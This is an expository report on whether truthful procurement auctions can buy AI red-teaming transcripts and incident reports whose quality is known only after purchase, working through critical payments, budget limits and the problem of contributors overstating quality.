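# Can truthful procurement auctions buy red-teaming and incident data whose quality is known only after purchase?

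## What is being bought, and what can the buyer not see?

In a procurement auction, sellers each name a price for supplying something to the buyer, and a rule fixed in advance determines who wins and how much they are paid. Public agencies and firms often buy this way, weighing price against quality. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that under a suitable auction rule, bidders can do no better than bid truthfully, which for a seller means naming their true cost. Many later papers have extended this idea.

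AI developers might use such an auction to buy records of attacks on their systems and accounts of the harm those systems cause in use. They want both kinds of data, and outsiders hold a good deal of each. In this report, a contributor is an outside person or organisation that offers such data for payment, and the buyer is the developer or a body acting for it. The buyer does not know what the data cost the contributor to produce, and it does not know how useful they are until it has evaluated them. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) describes the same two problems for statistical data in general, where usefulness is hard to judge before anyone signs a contract and the provider's internal cost is even harder to verify. A truthful auction can encourage contributors to state their costs honestly, but it is an open question how far it can also secure the quality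 of the data.

### A transcript and an incident report

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can find its weaknesses. OpenAI has brought in outside specialists, academic groups and firms that only do red teaming since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The company's own paper, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), lists what these testers commonly hand over: prompts with the system's responses (or whole conversations), the category of the problem, a risk level on some scale, and notes on how the tester chose that level. A red-team transcript is the record of the attempt, including the system's responses.

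In a hypothetical example, a nurse spends two weekends testing a developer's chat assistant in Portuguese and delivers 40 conversations. In six of them, the assistant gives firm dosing advice that the developer's policy reserves for clinicians. The nurse files the six under medical advice, marks them "medium" risk, and notes that a layperson might well act on the answers but that their errors are small.

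An incident report describes something that went wrong in use. Suppose a small building firm lets an AI agent pay its invoices, and over three weeks the agent pays one supplier twice, at a loss of €7,400. The firm's bookkeeper notices and reports it. The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 fields for such a report, seven of them mandatory. The bookkeeper would have to supply a title, a description, the AI system's part in the event (direct cause, in this case), information about the submitter, supporting material such as the payment log, a severity level and a type of harm. Steps to reproduce the incident are optional.

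Definitions of an incident differ. Perset and colleagues define an incident as an event that has led to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents, but note that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The broader definition suits a buyer of safety data better, because the developer would have learned nearly as much if the bookkeeper had caught the second payment before it left the account.

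Red-teaming transcripts and incident data differ in how a buyer can check them. A transcript records a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 12 reporting systems and proposes a better one, defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on the system's safety or security. Anyone with access to the same system can, in principle, try to reproduce the flaw. An incident happened once, to particular people, but users, victims, employees and companies may each hold part of the information about it, as Wei and Heim observe, so one party can sometimes corroborate or complete another's account.

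Costs also differ. The nurse's cost is mostly time and skill. The bookkeeper needs an hour or two, but the firm may dislike showing its payment records to a stranger. The cost a contributor reports should include both the work and any reluctance to share records, since Hu and colleagues let a seller's cost include privacy concerns and other opportunity costs as well as production expenses.

### From offer to payment

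A purchase of this kind runs through five steps.

1. Each contributor reports a cost and, under some rules, makes a quality claim: a statement before delivery of how useful the data will prove.
2. The buyer selects one or more winners by the announced rule.
3. The winners deliver their data.
4. The buyer evaluates what has arrived.
5. The buyer pays, either a sum that the rule fixed at selection or one that depends on the evaluation.

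A bounty, which is a price announced in advance for any submission that passes the buyer's review, does without the first two steps.

Hu and colleagues formalize this sequence for a buyer of statistical samples. Each seller who takes part states a price per sample and a quality. The buyer combines these into a score, picks the seller with the lowest score, and sets the price and the number of samples. After delivery, the buyer estimates quality from the samples themselves. If the estimate is worse than the seller claimed, the contract is void, so the buyer pays nothing and the seller bears the cost of producing the data.

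So the buyer has to choose among promises. It could ask to read the transcripts first, but a developer that has read six conversations about dosing advice already knows what the nurse found and has little left to pay for.

### Why the evaluation comes late

The buyer cannot tell how useful a file is just by reading it when it arrives. The developer's staff will usually first try to reproduce the finding. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one failed attempt proves little, and one success only slightly more. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, it required attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's AI agent to be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

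Checking even a simple threshold like that takes work. Suppose a buyer makes ten attempts and accepts any finding that recurs in five or more. A finding with a true rate of 50% will fail this check about 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% will pass about 15% of the time. With a hundred attempts and a pass mark of 50, the 30% finding would almost never pass, but the 50% finding would still fail nearly half the time.

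The system can change while the buyer is checking the data. Longpre and colleagues point out that users of a commercial model often cannot see which version they are using, and that an issue may not be reproducible once the developer has fixed it. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that a risk found earlier may be gone from an updated model. A buyer that takes two months to check the nurse's conversations may therefore be testing a different assistant from the one the nurse tested.

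The developer must also compare each finding with those it already has. The nurse's six conversations may duplicate something in the developer's files, and the nrse has little means of finding out. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. A contributor's quality claim is therefore partly a guess about what the developer already has, and an honest contributor can get it badly wrong.

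Then someone has to grade the finding. Ahmad and colleagues say that a key challenge after a red-teaming campaign is determining which examples fall under an existing policy and whether they violate it. If no policy applies, the team must decide whether to write one or to change the behaviour it wants from the model. They expected in 2024 that judging the risk of an output would require more and more knowledge as models improved, which means that the grader's time is a growing expense.

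Part of the value appears only when the developer uses the data. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI used its GPT-4 model to generate more examples from red-teamers' prompts, and built automated safety evaluations on selected topics. The value of a single prompt therefore depended on what the developer could make from it. A buyer that wants transcripts for training learns whether they help by training a model on them and measuring the result, which takes even longer.

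Incident reports are harder for the evaluator to check. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the user reached it, and the location, yet most of the reporting systems in the survey asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. If nobody can rerun the building firm's three weeks of invoices, the buyer has to rely on the payment log and on other witnesses, such as the supplier who received the money twice. By November 2025 the EU and California had adopted rules requiring AI companies to report certain incidents, but a customer's bookkeeper reports voluntarily.

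### The terms of mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules for people who have information the rule-maker needs and may gain by misstating it. Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* describes the field as rather unusual within economics for its engineering outlook.

Private information is what only one participant knows. For example, the nurse knows how many hours the 40 conversations took, but the developer does not.

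A mechanism consists of the participants' messages and a rule, fixed beforehand, that assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. This is Leonid Hurwicz's definition, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences summarised it in *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), when he shared the economics prize. In a data purchase, the messages are the contributors' reports and the outcome is a choice of winners and payments. One example is an auction in which everyone names a price, and the lowest bidder wins and is paid that price. This mechanism does not reward honest bids, because a nurse whose work cost $600 gains nothing by asking for $600 and so asks for more.

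A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or DSIC, when a truthful report is a best choice for each participant, whatever the others do. In symbols, for every participant, every false report and every combination of reports by the others,

gain(truth, others' reports) ≥ gain(false report, others' reports).

The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* states that in a truthful auction, telling the truth must be optimal even for someone who already knows what everyone else has reported. The usual example is Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a person who values a piano at $500 can do no better than bid $500. In a procurement auction, the corresponding price is the critical payment, the highest cost that a winner could have reported and still won.

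A Nash equilibrium offers a weaker guarantee. It is a set of strategies in which each participant's strategy is a best choice if the others keep to theirs. Suppose two reviewers grade the same findings and earn a fee only when their grades match. If both see the same thing, honest grading by both is an equilibrium, but it is also an equilibrium for both to write "low" on every finding. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* treats this as a common problem, since a mechanism may have several equilibria, some of which may be poor. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, participants know one another's private information only as probabilities, and each strategy is a best choice on average.

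Individual rationality means that a truthful participant does not expect to lose, on average, by taking part. A contributor with a cost of $600 who has an 80% chance of receiving $800, and otherwise receives nothing, gains $40 on average but loses $600 one time in five. *Mechanism Design* distinguishes this condition from the stricter "ex post" individual rationality, under which no truthful participant ever ends up worse off. When payment depends on a fallible test, a mechanism can easily meet the average condition and fail the strict one.

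### Truthful about what?

DSIC concerns truthful reports of private information, which in most of the theory means a participant's own preferences or costs. *Mechanism Design* mentions an exception, in which a bidder knows that the painting on sale is a forgery and therefore worth less to everyone else. Like most of the literature, it then sets this exception aside. But a contributor of safety data often does have private information that affects what the data is worth to others.

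The nurse can be truthful about cost, by reporting $600 when the work cost $600, and about quality, by promising six usable findings and delivering six. The data can also be genuine, meaning that the conversations took place and the assistant produced those words. Fabrication is delivering invented data as if someone had collected or observed them.

These can vary independently. One contributor may accurately report the cost of two weekends' work but exaggerate the results. Another may deliver genuine conversations that are worth nothing to a developer that already has a hundred like them. An invented incident report may look useful because it describes a kind of failure that does occur, yet mislead the buyer about how often it occurs.

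A mechanism may therefore protect one of these but not the others. The discussion below starts with costs, because economists devised truthful auctions for that case. It then covers quality claims, and finally whether the data is genuine.

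## How does a critical payment make contributors report their true costs?

A critical payment works because a winner's own report affects whether it wins, but other people's reports determine how much it receives. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* first made this argument for the second-price auction of a single object. Bidding less than the object is worth to you cannot lower the price, since someone else's bid sets it, and may lose you the object at a price you would have been willing to pay. Bidding more changes the outcome only when the price is above your value, in which case you win at a loss. Vickrey proposed the same rule for contracts, where the lowest bidder would win and receive the second-lowest bid. He also pointed out that bidders would no longer need to study their competitors and could put all their effort into working out their own value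 or cost.

When contributors offer different amounts of useful data, the buyer can compare scores instead of prices. Suppose three small red-teaming firms each offer a batch of transcripts, and the buyer wants only one and, unrealistically, already knows the quality of each. One unit of quality might be one reproducible finding that the developer does not yet have.

| Firm | True cost | Quality (units) | Score (cost per unit) |
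|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | 10 | $300 |
| B | $3,200 | 8 | $400 |
| C | $2,500 | 5 | $500 |

If all three report honestly, A wins with the lowest score. The buyer pays A at B's score, which comes to 400 × 10 = $4,000. This is A's critical payment because A would still have scored lower than B with any report below $4,000.

A makes a $1,000 profit if it reports its true cost. Reporting $2,000 or $3,900 instead changes nothing, because A still wins and is still paid $4,000. If A reports $4,200, its score rises to 420, B wins, and A makes no profit.

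A firm that would not win by reporting its true cost loses money if it under-reports enough to win. To beat A, B would have to report less than $2,400. Its critical payment would then be 300 × 8 = $2,400, which is $800 less than its cost. C would have to report less than $1,500 and would lose $1,000.

The buyer pays $1,000 more than A's cost, and it cannot save this money by paying A only the cost it reports. A would then report more than its true cost, and if A misjudged B's score and asked for too much, the buyer would end up buying B's more expensive data.

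### Why a lower report must never lose

A has a critical payment only because A wins with any report below a single cut-off and loses with any report above it. Economists call such a selection rule monotone.

Ordinary purchasing habits can give contributors a reason to misreport their costs. Suppose the buyer distrusts the cheapest offer and always picks the one with the middle score. If A, B and C score 300, 400 and 500, B wins. But A could win by reporting a cost of $4,500, because its score of 450 would then fall between B's and C's.

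No payment can give A a reason to always report its true cost under this rule. Hold the other two reports fixed, and let W be what A receives if it wins and L what it receives if it loses. If A's true cost is $3,000, an honest report loses, so A must not prefer winning, which requires W − 3,000 ≤ L. If A's true cost is $4,500, an honest report wins, so A must not prefer losing, which requires W − 4,500 ≥ L. W − L would then have to be both at most $3,000 and at least $4,500, which is impossible.

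The general proof uses the same pair of comparisons. Fix everyone else's reports. Let x(c) be the number of units the buyer takes from a contributor who reports a cost of c per unit, and let P(c) be the payment. Take two possible costs, c and a higher one, c′. A contributor with either cost must not gain by reporting the other:

P(c) − c·x(c) ≥ P(c′) − c·x(c′)

P(c′) − c′·x(c′) ≥ P(c) − c′·x(c)

Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves

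(c′ − c)·(x(c) − x(c′)) ≥ 0.

Since c′ is the higher cost, x(c) must be at least as large as x(c′). A contributor can therefore never sell more to a truthful mechanism by reporting a higher cost.

### Deriving the payment

The same two inequalities also determine the payment. Rearranged, they say that

c·(x(c) − x(c′)) ≤ P(c) − P(c′) ≤ c′·(x(c) − x(c′)).

So if a contributor sells some extra units by reporting c instead of c′, the buyer must pay for those units at a rate between c and c′. Bring the two costs together, and the rate for each unit becomes the highest cost at which the buyer would still have taken it. Adding up over all units gives

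P(c) = c·x(c) + ∫ x(u) du, with the integral running from c to infinity.

The first term is the reported cost times the quantity. The second adds up the quantities the buyer would still have taken at each higher reported cost. The buyer could also add a fixed sum that a contributor receives even for selling nothing, but it has no reason to. In the example, the buyer takes 10 units from A at any reported cost up to $400 per unit and none above that, so the payment is 300 × 10 + 100 × 10 = $4,000.

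Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved the corresponding result for a sale, where a bidder's chance of winning must not fall as its stated value rises. He required only that honest reporting be a Nash equilibrium, with each bidder's payoff averaged over the others' possible values. The derivation here holds for any fixed reports by the others, as the stronger DSIC guarantee requires.

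The integral matters more when the buyer can take part of a batch. Suppose the buyer takes all 10 of A's units if A has the lowest score and four if A has the second lowest. If A reported a cost between $400 and $500 per unit, it would still sell four units. A's payment is therefore 3,000 + 10 × 100 + 4 × 100 = $4,400, which equals six units at $400 each plus four at $500 each.

To check that honesty is a best choice, take a contributor whose true cost is c and who reports r. Its gain is

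P(r) − c·x(r) = (r − c)·x(r) + ∫ x(u) du, from r to infinity.

An honest report gains the integral from c to infinity. If the contributor over-reports, so that r is above c, honesty beats the false report by

∫ (x(u) − x(r)) du, from c to r.

This cannot be negative, because the buyer takes at least as much at the lower costs u as at r. If the contributor under-reports, honesty is better by

∫ (x(r) − x(u)) du, from r to c,

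which cannot be negative for the same reason.

In the version with partial purchases, A can lose money by either overstating or understating its cost. If A reports $450 per unit instead of its true $300, it sells four units for $2,000 and makes a profit of $800, compared with $1,400 for an honest report. If A's true cost were $450 and it reported $350, it would receive $4,400 for units that cost it $4,500, while an honest report would have earned it a profit of $200.

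As long as the buyer pays the promised sum, an honest contributor never ends up worse off, because their gain is an integral of quantities, which cannot be negative.

### What the buyer has to pay for honesty

The integral also has to be finite. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Procurement Auctions with Divisible Agents* (2022) restates Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos's theorem that a monotone rule has a payment that is truthful and never leaves an honest seller worse off if and only if this integral is finite. If A were the only firm and the buyer would take its data at any price, A would win whatever its cost, so there would be no critical payment.

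The buyer therefore needs a ceiling, which can also save money when there is competition. With a ceiling of $350 per unit, A would receive $3,500 instead of $4,000. The risk is that A's cost might have been $3,600, and the buyer would then have bought nothing. Myerson showed that an auctioneer who wants the best result on average should often accept this risk. In his example, a seller with no use for an object faces one bidder, who is equally likely to value it at any amount from 0 to 100. The seller should set a minimum price of 50, which brings in 25 on average.

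Since the runner-up's report sets the price, A and B could also collude to raise it. B expects to lose anyway, so it could agree to report $3,920. That would raise B's score to 490 and A's payment to $4,900, and A could share the extra $900 with B. Vickrey's argument for honest bidding explicitly assumed that bidders do not collude. He also noticed that suppliers could gain by merging. If A and B became one firm and offered only A's batch, C's score of 500 would set the price, and the buyer would pay $5,000.

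The buyer can also cheat. If the developer invents a rival offer with a score of 310, it pays A only $3,100. Vickrey worried about the equivalent trick in a sale, where a fake bid pushes up the price, and suggested that a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids. A developer would need a similar arrangement, because A can't otherwise know whether B exists.

### Why not pay for each contribution to the model?

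Machine-learning researchers have their own methods for valuing a dataset. Leave-one-out valuation measures how much worse a model performs without the dataset. Data Shapley averages the dataset's added value over every possible group of the other datasets. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that using either as the price gives sellers a reason to misstate their costs, even though both look fair.

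In this setting, everyone knows how data improve the buyers' models, but only each seller knows its own cost. A platform collects cost reports and decides how much data to take from each seller to maximise the improvement in the models minus the reported costs. This rule is provably monotone, so truthful payments exist.

Under leave-one-out payments, by contrast, a seller's best report is generally not its true cost. A seller that reports slightly more than its true cost sells slightly less data, which lowers its payment by roughly the cost it saves. But its report also changes how much data the platform takes from the other sellers. That changes the model's performance and therefore the seller's payment, and the payment formula ignores what the other sellers' data cost.

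The three red-teaming firms show how large the problem can be. Suppose each unit is worth $700 to the buyer, who buys one batch from the firm with the largest surplus of value over reported cost. A's surplus is $7,000 − $3,000 = $4,000, B's is $2,400 and C's is $1,000, so A wins. Without A, the buyer would have bought B's data, worth $5,600, so A's leave-one-out payment is $7,000 − $5,600 = $1,400. That is less than half of A's $3,000 cost, so A would do better to report a very high cost and lose.

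The formula deducts the value of B's data without allowing for the $3,200 that B's data would have cost. Adding the $3,200 back gives $4,600, which is A's critical payment under the surplus rule, because at a reported cost of $4,600 A's surplus falls to $2,400, the same as B's. This payment differs from the earlier $4,000 because the buyer now chooses by surplus instead of by score. The corrected sum is called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, and it equals what a seller's presence adds to the welfare of everyone else. Fan and colleagues prove that the VCG and Myerson payments are equal when the platform maximises welfare and can choose any allocation.

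Data Shapley also fails to make A report its true cost. If A is honest, its Shapley payment is about $3,617, so it gains about $617. If A instead reports $5,000, B wins and A delivers nothing, but the formula still awards A about $2,917 because A would have been chosen in the groups that do not include B. The buyer could refuse to pay losers, but the price would still be wrong. If A's true cost were $4,000, choosing A would still leave the largest surplus, but A would rather lose than accept $3,617.

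In the first simulation by Fan and colleagues, one buyer estimates an average by combining noisy estimates from three sellers. One seller's true cost factor is 5, and the others' reports stay fixed. This seller does best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. Fan and colleagues calculate that these misreports raise total social cost by 2% and 8% respectively. However, their formula for the leave-one-out figure uses a report of 6 instead of 9, so the 2% is probably too low. The Myerson and VCG payments were the same in this simulation, apart from numerical error.

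In the second example, a buyer mixes training data for a language model from several sellers, in shares that add up to one. A published formula with randomly drawn constants predicts the model's error from the mixture. The payments again ranked as the theory predicted. These examples illustrate the mathematics; they involved no real sellers and no model trained on purchased data.

They also prove that Myerson's payment is the smallest that keeps sellers honest without making any lose money by taking part. As derived above, the selection rule fixes the payment except for a constant, and a negative constant would make some honest seller lose money. So as long as the buyer picks the lowest score from these three firms, it cannot pay A less than $4,000 and still count on honest reports. To pay less, it would have to change the selection rule, for instance by adding a ceiling.

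*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) tested leave-one-out and two Shapley-based valuation scores with 12 common ways of filling in missing data, and found the scores unstable. A buyer who chooses the method could use that choice to push prices down.

Myerson's rule takes a lot of computation when value depends on training a model, because the platform has to work out what it would have bought at each higher cost to evaluate the integral. VCG payments need less computation, but still require retraining the model without each seller's data.

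The results also depend on everyone knowing the buyer's value for the data. Fan and colleagues show that when buyers and sellers both have private information, no mechanism can simultaneously guarantee honest reports, willing participation, an efficient choice and payments that need no outside subsidy. A developer that keeps its list of known flaws secret is in this position, although it can still commit to a price ceiling and run a truthful auction among contributors who bid below it.

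### An auction for language-model data

*Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) combines critical payments with measures of what the data add. Its Quality-Weighted Marginal-Incentive Auction has five steps.

1. The buyer gives each dataset a quality score between 0 and 1. By default, this is an equally weighted average of four automated measures: cleanliness, diversity, novelty and completeness of metadata.
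2. The buyer estimates each dataset's marginal value, meaning how much it would improve the model. Influence functions, for example, estimate this from the model's gradients without retraining it.
3. The buyer divides each reported cost by quality times marginal value. The result, which the authors call a virtual cost, does the same job as the scores of 300, 400 and 500 above.
4. Starting from the lowest virtual cost, the buyer accepts contributors until the next reported cost would take the total over the budget.
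5. The buyer pays each winner its critical payment.

The third step also has an adjustable version. The buyer can add a constant to the marginal value, so that a noisy estimate close to zero does not produce a very large virtual cost, and can give quality and marginal value more or less weight.

The selection is monotone because a winning contributor that lowers its reported cost moves up the list, where at least as much of the budget is left, so it still wins. Critical payments should therefore make honest cost reports a dominant strategy.

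The formula for the fifth step is wrong as printed, though. It sets the payment at the infimum, or lowest value, of the costs at which the contributor would still have won, which is zero for A. The payment should be the supremum, the upper end of the same range, which is $4,000. The pseudocode makes the same mistake by using the "smallest" winning cost. The error may come from the literature on sales, since the winning bidder in Myerson's auction pays the infimum of the winning bids, and the direction reverses when the auctioneer is buying. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) correctly defines the payment for purchases as the infimum of the costs at which the seller would lose. With this correction, the proof of honest cost reporting holds.

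The auction is also more vulnerable to collusion than Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues claim. They argue that contributors cannot jointly influence one another's critical payments unless they can transfer money. But B's report directly sets A's payment. B has no reason to help A without a side payment, but two firms that know each other can easily arrange one.

### Keeping the payments within a budget

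The fourth step keeps total reported costs within the budget. The paper concludes that the payments must stay within it too, but critical payments are usually higher than costs, so their total could exceed the budget.

Critical payments can add up to more than the buyer's budget. Suppose the budget is $10 and two contributors of equal quality have costs of $3 and $4. Both win, because their costs total $7. With the other's report unchanged, the first could have reported up to $6 and the second up to $7 without the total exceeding $10. Their critical payments are therefore $6 and $7, so the buyer owes $13.

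Singer identified this difficulty 15 years earlier. The buyer has to choose winners so that the payments stay within budget, but the payments depend on how it chooses. He gives an example in which a VCG auction picks every seller but one and owes each winner the entire budget.

His solution for equally useful items is a proportional-share rule. The buyer sorts the sellers from cheapest to most expensive and finds the largest number k such that the k-th seller's cost is no more than the budget divided by k. Those k sellers win, and each receives the budget divided by k or the (k+1)-th seller's cost, whichever is lower.

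In the small case, the second contributor's $4 is below $10 ÷ 2 = $5, so both win and each receives $5, for a total of $10. Either would have lost if it had reported more than $5, so $5 is the critical payment for both.

A third contributor's cost affects the payment. Suppose that cost is $4.50. Three winners would have to accept $3.33 each, which is below that cost, so only two still win, and the buyer pays each of them $4.50. If the buyer paid them $5 instead, the third contributor could report a cost of $3.90, displace the contributor whose cost is $4, and collect $5 for work that cost it $4.50.

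When quality differs, Singer's rule shares the budget in proportion to value. Suppose the buyer in the running example has $8,000 and can purchase several batches. Under the greedy rule of Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, A and B win, because their costs total $6,200 and adding C's would bring the total to $8,700. A could have reported up to $4,800 and B up to $4,000 and still won, so the buyer owes them $8,800, which is $800 over budget. Under Singer's rule, A and B also win, but they split the $8,000 over 18 units, so A receives about $4,444 and B about $3,556.

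To stay within the budget, the rule may buy fewer items than a buyer who knew every cost could afford, but Singer proves that it always buys at least half as many when the items are equally useful. Suppose the buyer who knew every cost could afford 10 items. The five cheapest must each cost no more than a fifth of the budget, since otherwise the other five would together exceed it. The proportional rule therefore accepts at least five.

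No truthful mechanism of this kind can guarantee a better fraction. Take a budget of $10 and two sellers, each with a cost of $5.10. The buyer can afford only one and must choose it if it wants any guarantee at all. Now suppose that seller's cost were $1. It would still win, and the buyer would still have to pay it at least $5.10, because it could have reported that much and won. This leaves too little for the other seller, although a buyer who knew both costs could have had both items for $6.10. (Singer proves this limit for mechanisms that do not choose at random.)

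Red-teamers often find the same flaws, so the value of one batch depends on which others the buyer takes. If the buyer ranks contributors by what each adds to those already chosen, the simple proportional rule is no longer truthful, because a contributor's reported cost changes its place in the ranking, which changes its measured contribution and so its payment. Singer constructed a more complicated, partly random mechanism that is truthful and stays within budget, but he proved only that it achieves at least about 1/118 of the best achievable value on average. He expected better analysis to improve this figure.

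Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues avoid the circularity by estimating in advance each dataset's average marginal value across groups of other datasets. But two firms with the same 10 findings can then both score well and win, so the buyer pays twice for the same findings. Singer considered a similar approach using Shapley values and found that it can fall short of the best result by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of sellers.

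### Paying partly in future revenue

A buyer with little cash might offer contributors a share of what the model later earns. Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues propose this as a "Marginal Utility Token" contract. Each chosen contributor receives a share of a future pool of revenue or usage rights, proportional to its quality times its marginal value. They also propose a mixture in which a fraction ρ of the reward is the critical payment in cash and the remaining 1 − ρ is the contributor's share of the pool.

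They state that the mixture keeps cost reports truthful and never leaves a contributor worse off. Both proofs fail, because the formula for the contributor's gain leaves out part of the cost. It reads

gain = ρ·(critical payment − cost) + (1 − ρ)·share of pool.

But the contributor bears its whole cost however the buyer divides the reward. The correct formula is

gain = ρ·(critical payment) + (1 − ρ)·share of pool − cost.

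Suppose the buyer pays half in cash, and A, as the only winner, is entitled to the whole pool. If the pool is worth $1,000, A receives half of $4,000 plus half of $1,000, or $2,500. A then loses $500, although the printed formula gives a gain of $1,000. A would do better to over-report its cost and lose the auction.

If the pool is worth $10,000, A is instead tempted to underreport its cost. If A's true cost is $4,300, an honest report loses to B, but by reporting $3,000, A wins, receives $7,000 and gains $2,700. The pool share distorts reports because its size does not depend on the cost at which A stops winning. If everyone knew what the pool would be worth, the buyer could fix this by adjusting the cash so that cash and share together equalled the critical payment. The paper itself notes that future revenue is hard to audit and that contributors would have to believe in the product's success.

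They say in their abstract that the auction and its variants obtain "substantially more useful data" for the same budget than schemes that pay by volume or rely on trust. They report no experiment or simulation to support this and leave real-world pilots to future work.

### Where the quality figures come from

Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues formally define DSIC only for reported costs, and their proof assumes that quality and marginal value are verifiable and that the contributor cannot manipulate them. Their introduction, however, describes DSIC as if it would also lead providers to hand over complete, unaltered datasets without fabricated data. They also list metadata tampering among the tricks that a DSIC mechanism should deter.

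The proposed measures do not clearly satisfy this assumption. The metadata measure is the proportion of expected fields that the contributor has validly filled in, so a contributor can raise it by filling in more fields. Other measures suit safety data badly. The cleanliness measure counts broken words and unusual characters as errors, but an attack on a chat assistant may consist of these. The novelty measure compares each sentence with a public collection of five million sentences, which does not show whether the developer already has the finding.

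The buyer also needs the scores before it chooses the winners, so someone has to examine the data before the sale. The paper suggests a public evaluation service, with contributors encrypting their data and releasing the keys only if they win. Alternatively, contributors could prove cryptographically that their data meet a quality threshold, but the paper does not show how to do this for a measure as complicated as a dataset's effect on a language model.

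Research on budgeted auctions commonly makes the same assumption about quality. Singer's buyer knows the value of every possible set of items. *Optimal Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Additive Valuations* (2019) gives each seller a private cost and a publicly known value. *From Welfare to Utility* (2026) presents a DSIC auction whose inputs are reported costs, known valuations and a budget. For the three red-teaming firms, this means the buyer has entered 10, 8 and 5 units before any firm reports a cost.

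## What goes wrong when contributors also state their own quality?

A buyer that cannot judge quality in advance might ask the three firms to report both their costs and their quality. The buyer would then score each firm from its reports and use the runner-up's score to set the winner's payment, as before.

Suppose A and C answer honestly, but B, whose transcripts are worth eight units, claims 12. B's score falls from 400 to about 267, below A's 300, so B wins. The buyer pays B 300 × 12 = $3,600, and B makes a profit of $400 instead of nothing. The buyer gets eight units at $450 each instead of the 10 units at $400 each it would have got if B had been honest.

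The false claim lowers B's score, so B wins. It also raises B's payment, because the buyer multiplies A's score by the number of units B claims. Each additional unit B claims adds $300, so claiming 20 would bring in $6,000. A also has an incentive to exaggerate, even though it would win anyway. If the others are honest, A can raise its payment from $4,000 to $6,000 by claiming 15 units.

B may not be lying, since it may have 12 findings and not know that the developer already has four of them. An auction that picks the lowest score tends to favour the contributor who most overestimates their own data.

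If the buyer caps claims at 20 units, each firm does best to claim 20, whatever the others do. The scores are then 150 for A, 160 for B and 125 for C, so C wins and receives 150 × 20 = $3,000 for five real units, or $600 each. Because the three claims are equal, the buyer has in effect held an ordinary lowest-cost auction in which C is paid A's cost. All three firms still do best to report their true costs, but the buyer learns nothing about quality from their claims.

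In the auction that Hu and colleagues study, the winner's total payment does not depend on its own claimed quality, but the number of samples it owes falls as that claim rises. A seller that says its samples are twice as informative as they are can therefore deliver half as many for the same money. If that seller would have won anyway, the buyer's statistical error doubles, and the buyer's combined loss from error and payment rises by half. Hu and colleagues conclude that a seller can always increase its profit by exaggerating if nobody checks its claim.

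### Why no payment rule can fix this

Changing the payment formula will not help if it still uses only the contributors' reports. A contributor's gain is the buyer's payment, minus its own cost if it wins, so its true quality does not affect how much it gains from a given report.

Another contributor might have the same $3,200 cost as B but only two usable findings. It would gain exactly as much as B from any given report, so the same report would be best for both. The buyer therefore cannot reward B for reporting eight usable findings without also rewarding the other contributor for making the same claim.

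Perhaps a clever rule could at least leave both of them with no reason to lie. To see what such a rule would look like, fix the other firms' reports, and let T(q) be the critical payment for a contributor that claims q units. A contributor with cost c then gains

T(q) − c if T(q) is above c, and nothing otherwise.

The contributor will therefore claim the q with the highest T(q). In the auction above, T(q) is 300q when A has the best rival score, so B wants to claim the highest quality it can. The only way to remove this incentive is to make T(q) the same for every q. But then the claim affects neither who wins nor what the winner receives, and the buyer gains nothing by asking for it.

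Lotteries and partial purchases don't help. Let x(u, q) be the quantity the buyer takes from a contributor that reports cost u and claims quality q. A contributor that reports its cost honestly gains the integral of x(u, q) over all u above its true cost. Honest quality claims are safe only if this integral is the same for every q, whatever the true cost. The quantity x(u, q) must then also be the same for every q, except perhaps at isolated values of u. Paying losers a consolation fee that depends on their claim also fails, because contributors who expect to lose would claim whatever earns the largest fee.

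### When the cheapest data are the worst

Without later evidence of quality, the buyer can infer it only from the cost reports. A lowest-cost auction can therefore be worse than no competition.

Economists call this problem adverse selection. In procurement, it arises when low-cost suppliers also supply low quality, so an auction that favors low costs also favors low quality. In a 1992 working paper, Manelli and Vincent observed that when sellers have private information about quality, choosing the lowest bidder typically gets the buyer the lowest-quality object. The published version, *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (1995), found that auctions are frequently inefficient for procurement, and that the best procedure is often to make take-it-or-leave-it offers to potential suppliers one at a time, in a set order.

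Whether the buyer should hold an auction depends on how fast quality rises with cost. Suppose two contributors each have a cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $4,000. The buyer can hold a second-price auction, or pick one contributor at random and offer $4,000, which either would accept. The average batch is worth $6,000 to the buyer in both rows of the table.

| Value of a batch to the buyer | Buyer's average gain from an auction | Buyer's average gain from a random choice at $4,000 |
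|---|---|---|
| $4,000 plus the contributor's cost | $2,667 | $2,000 |
| Three times the contributor's cost | $1,333 | $2,000 |

On average, the lower of the two costs is $1,333 and the higher is $2,667. The auction buys from the cheaper contributor and pays the other one's cost. In the first row, it gets a batch worth $5,333 for $2,667, and in the second it gets one worth only $4,000 for the same price. The random choice costs more, but the average contributor's batch is worth enough to make up for it.

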